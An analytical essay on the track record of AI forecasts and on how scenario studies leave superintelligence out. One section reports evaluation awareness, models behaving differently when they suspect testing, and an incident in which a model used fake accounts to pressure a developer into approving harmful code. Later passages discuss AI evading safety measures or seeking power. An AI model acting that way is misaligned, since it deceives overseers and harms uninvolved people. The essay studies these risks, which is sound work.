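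The panel made a similar mistake about software. METR's "80 percent time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the panel answered a question about it in spring 2026, the record was an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel expected by December had already happened.

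The largest errors were about mathematical research. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Navier–Stokes proof came in 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast came true, but it would have given nobody a reason to prepare for 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

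### Errors in one direction

Nearly all of these forecasters predicted that AI would overtake experts later than it did. People with no knowledge of when something will happen should guess too early about as often as too late, so a long run of errors in the same direction suggests a bias.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged gains in test scores by percentage points rather than by proportion. When progress is steady in proportional terms, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

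Other people avoided these errors with the information available at the time. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. Some people responded before OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, so the table gives later scores in brackets where o3 made a large difference.

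| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
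| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, and it was higher than the one Todd made several months later for a date a year further away. So the information needed for a good forecast was available, and the forecasts differed because people used it differently.

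The respondents' explanations suggest that extending the trend worked better than reasoning from how hard a test looked. On RE-Bench, respondents whose forecasts were close to the result tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents argued that the test was difficult instead of extending the trend.

These forecasters were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Expecting this so soon does not seem to have made their forecasts more accurate. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance.

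Bias therefore explains the errors about timing better than a limit on knowledge does. But it is hard to know how large a correction to make, because the errors are not independent. One unexpected acceleration after 2024 would make forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all too low, so eighteen months of misses may reflect a single large surprise.

Expert forecasts have also not always been too slow. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged them, on the whole, "just right". Other forecasts have been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Moving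 every forecast earlier by the same amount would have made that scenario less accurate.

### What AI produced and how people responded

Forecasts of AI's effects have a more mixed record. Revenue forecasts, like forecasts of its abilities, were much too low. The companies in AI Digest's survey earned almost twice what the median respondent expected, and their combined revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. Superforecasters later predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

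In contrast, most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Several prominent people had expected larger effects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions, five of which had come due by August. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code in 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

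A few companies control how quickly AI's abilities improve, and anyone can measure the results. Thousands of hospitals decide separately whether to employ radiologists, and must consider patients, insurers and the law in addition to how well a program reads scans. People also responded less than forecasters expected. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey thought the share of Americans most worried about technology would more than quadruple in 2025, but it rose by well under half. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects like these partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

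Forecasters who expected slow AI progress and little economic change may have been right about the economy partly because two errors cancelled out. They underestimated AI progress, but many of them probably also overestimated how much such progress would affect jobs. If they had known in early 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within two years, many would probably have predicted larger effects on jobs than anyone has seen.

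A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated assumption is true. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports on a small pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that collected such forecasts. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI reached certain hypothetical levels of ability at AI research.

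Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance and down from about 20 points a year earlier. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the challenges that remain. Forecasts on these questions are harder to score, because when the condition turns out to be false, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been true. Any forecast about the effects of superintelligence is conditional on somebody building it, so it is a kind of forecast on which neither people nor AI systems have much of a record.

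### 2027 or 2050

Forecasters still disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its panel as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

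The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects far more capable AI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which comes close to superintelligence. They put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

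Differences in definition explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace researchers at an AI company without being able to do a tax lawyer's work, so the group's first milestone could come well before the panel's AGI. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is a higher standard than the panel's AGI, which has to beat only most professionals, so on definitions alone it should arrive later.

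Some details of the panel's question push its date back. The system has to be on sale at a reasonable cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, which could take time. Questions about what a panel will later say are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report because of an error with such a question, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel also had to allow for governments possibly slowing AI down, and it answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes proof. All this might account for several years, but probably not for more than twenty.

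The two groups also disagree when they use the same definition. The panel's median expert expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow from an hour and a half to eight hours in about ten months, by early 2027.

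Much of the remaining disagreement is about I. J. Good's old argument that machines able to design machines will speed up progress. METR wrote in 2025 that some people expected the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be that dramatic. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as AI alone speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent.

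Their new dates therefore depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would undo much of the change. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of 2026 and April. Extending a trend also requires choosing an endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace those engineers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

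The panel's forecasts are also uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in them came from disagreement between the experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For AGI, the middle range of the experts' forecasts is 2039 to 2065.

All of these are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. No forecast about a world that contains superintelligence has come due, and the forecasts people have scored mostly looked a year or two ahead. *2025 in AI predictions* notes that many people expect very large effects by 2030, a prediction nobody can grade yet. Vinge placed his prediction horizon after the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so the accuracy of forecasts about its approach would neither support nor refute his claim.

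### Predicting behaviour from tests

Developers make another kind of forecast whenever they release a model. They expect it to behave in real use much as it did in tests. This inference is weaker if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently in each.

As AI models have improved, they have become better at recognising when they are being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, and a later model, Mythos Preview, appeared more aware than the company's best public model at the time. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said the model's frequent suspicion of being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

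The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a figure of 96 percent. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), this is the share of episodes in one test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. An episode counted if the possibility came up at all, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test or behaved differently as a result.

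Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that, using tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed such a connection, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, developers cannot tell how much to discount good behaviour in a test.

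A model that suspects it is being tested may behave badly, although the usual fear is that it will behave well. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an older model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve harmful code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead with attacks that it said would harm real people when the researchers asked directly. Asking a model about its actions is therefore not a reliable way to predict them either.

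Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Newer models did better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Anthropic favours the training explanation and offers some evidence for it. The cause matters for forecasting because improvements from training should carry over to real use, while those that depend on detecting a test may not.

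Testers can reduce the problem. AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with the software it was based on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. Office work of this kind is fairly easy to imitate, but it would be much harder to stage a convincing opportunity for a superintelligence to take control of a company or a country without actually giving it one.

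## How analyses leave superintelligence out

Many analysts make no forecasts about superintelligence because such forecasts are so hard to test. Here, "exclusion" means leaving superintelligence out of an analysis for any reason. Analysts defend exclusion with four arguments: that nobody can predict what superintelligence would do, that it probably won't arrive in the period they care about, that the concept makes no sense, and that it lies outside their task. Writers often fail to separate these arguments, although each needs a different kind of support.

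### Four reasons and what each one needs

An analyst who leaves superintelligence out because it is unpredictable has to show that nobody can say anything about a world with superintelligence that is definite enough to help the intended readers. Vinge's principle is not enough to show this, because it concerns only a smarter agent's exact actions. Even if the analyst can show it, the argument, like Vinge's, gives no reason to avoid estimating when superintelligence will arrive.

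An analyst who leaves superintelligence out because it is improbable needs a forecast with a date and at least a rough probability. Such a forecast can go out of date, as the AI Futures Project's did when the group moved its dates sharply within a few months. The analyst also has to explain why the remaining chance is small enough to ignore, since an unlikely event can still be worth preparing for, as when homeowners insure against fire.

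The claim that superintelligence is an incoherent concept requires an argument about the concept, and forecasts are irrelevant to that argument. If "superintelligence" is like "the largest whole number", assigning it a probability makes no sense. A single workable definition would defeat this objection, though superintelligence might still be impossible to build.

An analyst can treat superintelligence as outside the task without holding any view about AI, provided the analysis still serves its purpose. Someone who draws up next year's school timetables can ignore superintelligence even if they expect it in 2028. This condition is easy to show for a timetable but much harder to show for a thirty-year pension forecast.

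Some of these reasons conflict. If the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, there is nothing to call unlikely or unpredictable. Superintelligence could be both unlikely and unpredictable, but neither is evidence for the other. A person's inability to picture a world with superintelligence is weak evidence that it won't come about, though it is easy to treat it as strong evidence.

### Electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution

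In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will change society greatly but over decades, and that people can keep under control. Part of the essay describes a future in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today" and people spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

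Narayanan and Kapoor say they "do not know" what will come after the world they describe, and they do not claim that progress will end there. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like but would have found it "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". If the world they describe arrives, they expect that people will then be better able to see what is coming next.

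The comparison is reasonable as a claim about knowledge. People in the 1780s lacked the physics behind electric motors, just as people in the tenth century lacked the physics behind air conditioning. But ignorance in the 1780s did little harm, because electricity came slowly. About a century passed between the first steam-powered cotton mills and Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that electricity then took nearly 40 more years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. People had generations to revise their expectations, and waiting to learn more is a good plan only if there is time to act on what is learned.

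Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this dependence in a single sentence, writing that they find it neither necessary nor useful to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Their exclusion therefore depends more on fast takeoff being improbable than on the future being unpredictable. In a fast takeoff the future would be at least as hard to predict, but nobody would get the chance to reassess later that they are counting on.

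Narayanan and Kapoor argue against fast takeoff by separating improvements in AI methods from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which developers used to improve the cars. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving they could add in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences or AI has to learn from experiments on people and organisations. They add that their argument would hold no matter how fast methods improved.

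They returned to this point in a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Critics had asked why they paid so little attention to AI that improves itself. They replied that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

This is a strong argument about how soon AI will change hospitals, courts and factories, but a weaker one about how soon a superintelligence could exist. Mathematics needs no clinical trials, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. A company might have a system that far exceeds experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work while most of its customers are still learning to use the previous one. Some intellectual work does depend on slow experiments, so Narayanan and Kapoor may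 be right that nobody can build such a system quickly, but slow adoption alone does not show that they are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a practical way to take the second look. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, and want to turn it into an early warning system that detects when agents cross thresholds for large effects in particular fields. The value of a warning depends on how long people have between hearing it and needing to act, which again depends on the speed of takeoff.

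### Whether the concept makes sense

The essay also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and the guide calls it "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a familiar kind of chart that places species along a single line of intelligence, with future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a way to measure it on one scale. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment. People owe most of their power to knowledge and tools, not to biology. In this sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology, though their brains are much the same. AI is one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

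Robin Hanson made a similar objection to Vinge's ladder of minds in 1998, and it works well against a ladder. But one can define superintelligence without a ladder, as AI that is far ahead of the best human experts in nearly every field. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that this could happen, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that AI would get far ahead of people who use AI themselves.

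In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that AI already outperforms people at chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They think few important tasks are like this, because most do not reward sheer speed of calculation. In many fields, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

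So the conceptual objection becomes an empirical claim, which evidence can count against. In summer 2026, professional forecasters and the best AI systems nearly tied, which is compatible with the prediction about forecasting. An AI lead as large as the professionals' lead a year earlier would contradict it.

### The median outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their task to describing what they see as the median outcome, and they have not tried to put probabilities on it. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis than they could give it.

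An accurate description of a forecaster's median outcome would leave out superintelligence whether they put its chance within fifteen years at 20 percent or at one in a million. Unless the forecaster also gives probabilities, a reader cannot tell these two views apart.

The *AI 2027* team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035 or 2045. In *AI as Normal Technology* they decline, because they consider such scenario forecasting "only a meaningful activity within" the worldview of *AI 2027*. They think people and institutions will choose among very different futures. They call the social effects of AI even three to five years from now "anyone's guess", though they think technical progress is easier to predict.

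This unpredictability differs from Vinge's because it comes from human choices, not from minds greater than ours. It may well be the more serious problem for forecasting AI's effects on society. But it applies to chatbots as much as to superintelligence, so it doesn't justify leaving out superintelligence in particular.

### Two sets of British scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science has twice limited how far its AI scenarios go, three years apart. It developed the first set in 2023, in time for an international summit on AI safety that November, and published it in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. Officials consulted more than 70 experts and picked out five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. After they removed the inconsistent ones, 13 remained,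 and experts voted to choose the final five.

The capability scale in this set of scenarios ends at "Initial AGI", a system that can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. The office leaves superintelligence off the scale and lists it as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that is "possible, but not likely" by 2030. Another wildcard is that people have implants to enhance their minds. The office suggests that policymakers use wildcards as shocks to test their plans. It says superintelligence may be worth considering because its effects could be so large, but none of the five scenarios includes it.

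The office says it left superintelligence out because it is not likely to arrive by a certain date, and doesn't claim that the subject is unknowable. However, it defines superintelligence very strictly, as AI that exceeds all humans at all tasks following an "intelligence explosion". AI that only beats the best experts at nearly everything would meet an easier standard, so it should come sooner, and the office did not say that this was also "not likely".

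Superintelligence does appear in one scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", as something people fear. A large company launches a system it calls AGI, and there is convincing evidence that it might be able to improve itself rapidly. Existing safety measures have contained this so far, but some researchers worry that the system could evade them and set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenario ends in 2030 without settling whether they are right. Some experts the office consulted thought even this was implausible by then, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

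By June 2026 the Government Office for Science had rewritten all the scenarios. The most capable AI in the new set outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Two of the other scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", roughly meet the office's definition of AGI, which is human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. The office gives them a capability score of 3 out of 5, whereas three years earlier something close to AGI was at the top of the scale.

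"Take-Off", the only scenario with a score of 5, falls just short of superintelligence. Its AI systems are better than experts at almost everything, but they have "significant advantages" only in certain fields, whereas a superintelligence would be far ahead in nearly every field.

The new set of scenarios has no glossary entry for superintelligence and no longer lists wildcards. The office explains in an annex how it renamed, merged and rescored the scenarios, but not why it dropped the superintelligence wildcard. Officials could read in the first set that superintelligence was unlikely by 2030 and decide whether they agreed. The new scenarios come closer to superintelligence, but with less explanation of why they stop short of it.

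### Why 2030, and why no probabilities

The office explains its end date by saying that AI is advancing so rapidly that an account of particular models would soon be out of date, so the scenarios focus on important outcomes by 2030. This is a good reason to write about outcomes instead of models, but it does not explain why the scenarios end in 2030 rather than 2035.

The 2030 date was also closer, four years away in 2026 compared with seven for the first set in 2023. Over those three years, the office came to think AI might do more by 2030. As a result, the AI in "Take-Off" arrives in 2029 and the main story ends about a year later, before most of the AI's effects would be felt.

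The Government Office for Science also excludes estimates of likelihood from its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. There is also a practical reason to exclude these estimates, since officials who knew which scenario was most likely might prepare for that one and neglect the others.

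But the office still has to make some judgement of likelihood, because it decides which futures are plausible enough to include. Leaving a future out treats it as not worth planning for. The office had made this judgement openly with the wildcard, but readers of the 2026 set have to infer it for anything beyond "Take-Off".

Each scenario does have a short section on the years to 2040, which the office warns are much more uncertain. For "Take-Off", this section covers economic growth, employment, American control over access to AI, and conflict over supply chains. It also raises the possibility that AI systems will take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which in the worst case could threaten human existence. It does not discuss whether these systems will become still more capable, although AI research is already automated in this scenario and has set off "rapid recursive improvements".

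The closest description of superintelligence is in the outlook for a milder scenario, "Transformation Economy". After 2030, the complete automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that "vastly outperform expert humans at most cognitive tasks", and people would struggle to understand their reasoning. So the office has considered the possibility, but not in its most extreme scenario, where a reader might look for it.

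According to the annex on the evidence behind the scenarios, misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not act as its operators intend, may be manageable at human level but becomes a critical problem if it exceeds human intelligence, because it could then easily outsmart and deceive people. The same annex advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold of AGI, since AI could transform society well before reaching it. This is sound advice about the period before AGI, but it does not address what might happen afterwards.

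Government departments can set a later end date themselves, as the Department of Health and Social Care has done. It took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, assumed high capability, and extended each one further into the future to see how the health and care system would cope under more extreme conditions.

### A limit set by capability

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) limits its scope by level of AI ability instead of by date. It covers harms large enough to significantly damage humanity and sorts them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on technical measures against misuse and misalignment.

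DeepMind's analysis covers "Exceptional AGI", meaning AI that is at least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The term comes from a scale that DeepMind researchers had proposed earlier, which has one higher level, for AI that outperforms everybody. The analysis leaves that level out, although the researchers take it seriously and see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level. They justify this scope by assuming that progress is roughly continuous. If capabilities do not make large sudden jumps, developers will see more dangerous systems coming and have time to adapt.

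Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be gradual. DeepMind makes a similar bet about AI's capabilities, which it expects to advance without large jumps. Either could be right even if the other is wrong. Continuous progress can also be very fast, in which case developers would see each step coming but have little time to prepare for it.

This division of labour is reasonable for a company that has to make its next model safe, but less satisfactory for readers who want to know whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe. The Canadian policy researchers Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite DeepMind's paper in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) for its survey of the most promising safety methods. They point out that DeepMind itself says even these methods apply only to systems with "current or near-future capabilities".

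### Powerful AI in a world like today's

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed another approach, which he called "nearcasting". The analyst supposes that AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives while the world is otherwise much like today's. For example, the analyst might suppose that a company builds it soon, with methods similar to those already in use. The analyst then asks what the company, its rivals and governments should do.

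Nearcasting makes the questions concrete. An analyst can ask how a particular kind of company would test a particular kind of model without first guessing what politics or computing will be like in 2050. If the world changes before the AI arrives, the analyst can revise the answers. A nearcast is conditional on powerful AI coming soon and is not a prediction that it will.

Nearcasting does not rule out superintelligence by definition, and its users take very powerful AI more seriously than most analysts do. But the world would stop resembling the present one soon after such AI came into use, so the method is most informative about the period just before and after its arrival, and becomes less informative the longer a superintelligence has been at work.

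### Scenarios that keep superintelligence in

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Three of the five scenarios in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop include superintelligence.

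Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios in much the same way as the British office. They considered five possible levels of AI in 2030, from no further progress to superintelligence. AI might be controllable or uncontrollable, and there might be many leading developers, two, or only one. This gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five. The British office had chosen its first set partly by how plausible each future was by 2030, but they deliberately favoured extreme futures, because these pose harder problems and governments tend to neglect them.

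Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be as great as that between an adult human and an insect, and that people might then understand its thoughts no better than an insect understands ours. Vinge made a similar comparison with a goldfish. Cass-Beggs and da Mota still went on to describe three futures with superintelligence.

Describing the futures "Hypercompetition", "Hyperpower" and "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence) doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence is thinking. In "Hypercompetition", there are two or more superintelligences that people can control, and the main danger is a war fought at machine speed. In "Hyperpower", there is only one, and whoever controls it might become a global tyrant. In "Rogue ASI", nobody is in control, which threatens humanity's existence. The futures differ in how many superintelligences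 there are and who controls them. These descriptions are coarse, but a defence ministry can see from them that the futures call for different treaties.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota included controllable superintelligence among their scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, even though they think human control over it is highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. A scenario can therefore be worth including because people are pursuing it, regardless of how likely they are to succeed.

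They also answer the argument that superintelligence is too improbable to include. They write that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 percent, the consequences would be so large that governments would be irresponsible to have no plans. This argument assumes that some useful preparation is possible, and it doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. But it does mean that anyone who excludes superintelligence as improbable needs to say how improbable they think it is.

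Their own scenarios also leave out the level at which AI roughly matches human experts, because they regard it as "highly transitory and unstable". They reason that once one such system exists, its owners could run many copies of it at high speed, so superintelligence would be immediate or imminent. But many fast copies of an expert may amount only to Vinge's weak superhumanity. If a better kind of mind takes another ten years to develop, none of the five scenarios will describe the world during those years. The British "Take-Off" comes much closer, so a government that used both sets of scenarios would be better prepared than one that used either alone.

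### Limits that readers can see and limits they can't

An analysis can exclude superintelligence by date, by capability or by assumption, and most use more than one of these.

| Analysis | Latest date | Most capable AI | Assumption that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | Far more advanced than in 2025 | No fast takeoff |
| Government Office for Science, first set | 2030 | Initial AGI | Superintelligence is unlikely by 2030 |
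| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040 | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | None given | At least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at many tasks | No large jumps in capability |
| Karnofsky's nearcasting | Around the arrival of powerful AI | Powerful enough to transform the world | The rest of the world resembles the present |
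| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2030 | Superintelligence | AI does not stay at human level for long |

An analysis's end date is its easiest limit to notice, since it is often in the title, but it is harder to tell what the date leaves out, because that depends on how quickly AI advances. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 probably thought a study ending in 2030 would leave out very little that was likely to happen. If the AI Futures Project's latest dates are even roughly right, a 2030 end date no longer justifies leaving out AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

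Readers can detect a limit on capability if the analyst shows them the whole scale. DeepMind's scale names a further level, so anyone who looks it up can see what is missing. The Government Office for Science charts each scenario with scores from 0 to 5, and "Take-Off" gets a 5 for capability. The office explains in the text that a 5 is the upper end of what it considers plausible for 2030, not an absolute maximum. Someone who looked only at the charts would reasonably conclude that AI could not get any more capable.

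Assumptions are the hardest to detect, because an analyst may state one only in passing or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor state theirs, but a reader who remembers the comparison with electricity and forgets the sentence about fast takeoff will think they stopped because nobody could know more. A reader can look for an assumption by asking what event would make the analysis useless, then checking whether the analyst explains why that event won't happen. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the event is a rapid rise in what AI can do in the world, and they argue against it at length. For the 2026 British scenarios, it is further rapid improvement after "Take-Off", and the office doesn't argue for or against it.

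The kind of limit also affects what readers can do about it. The Department of Health and Social Care could extend the British scenarios by adding years, but a longer time frame would not by itself bring superintelligence into *AI as Normal Technology*, because an account of 2045 that still assumed no fast takeoff could also leave it out.

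## How leaving superintelligence out changes the conclusions

An analysis that leaves out superintelligence can still be right about the world it describes. Suppose an actuary calculates that a pension fund has a 90 percent chance of being able to pay everyone in 2045, provided that nobody builds superintelligence before then. This conditional forecast may be excellent. But if the trustees then tell members that their pensions are 90 percent safe, they have dropped the condition and are making a forecast the actuary never made.

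### What the missing condition hides

A simple formula connects the two forecasts. If p is the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2045, the fund's overall chance of being able to pay is

(1 − p) × (chance without superintelligence) + p × (chance with it).

If p is 30 percent, the first part is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. The second part is between 0 and 30 percent, even if nobody has any idea how the fund would do in a world with superintelligence. The overall chance is therefore between 63 and 93 percent. Trustees who quote 90 percent have assumed, probably without noticing, either that superintelligence is almost impossible or that it would hardly affect the fund.

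The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. This falls short of superintelligence, but the economists gave it only a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for American economic growth up to 2050 was 3.5 percent a year if the scenario happened, and 2.5 percent when they took every possibility into account. The faster rate would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the slower one would.

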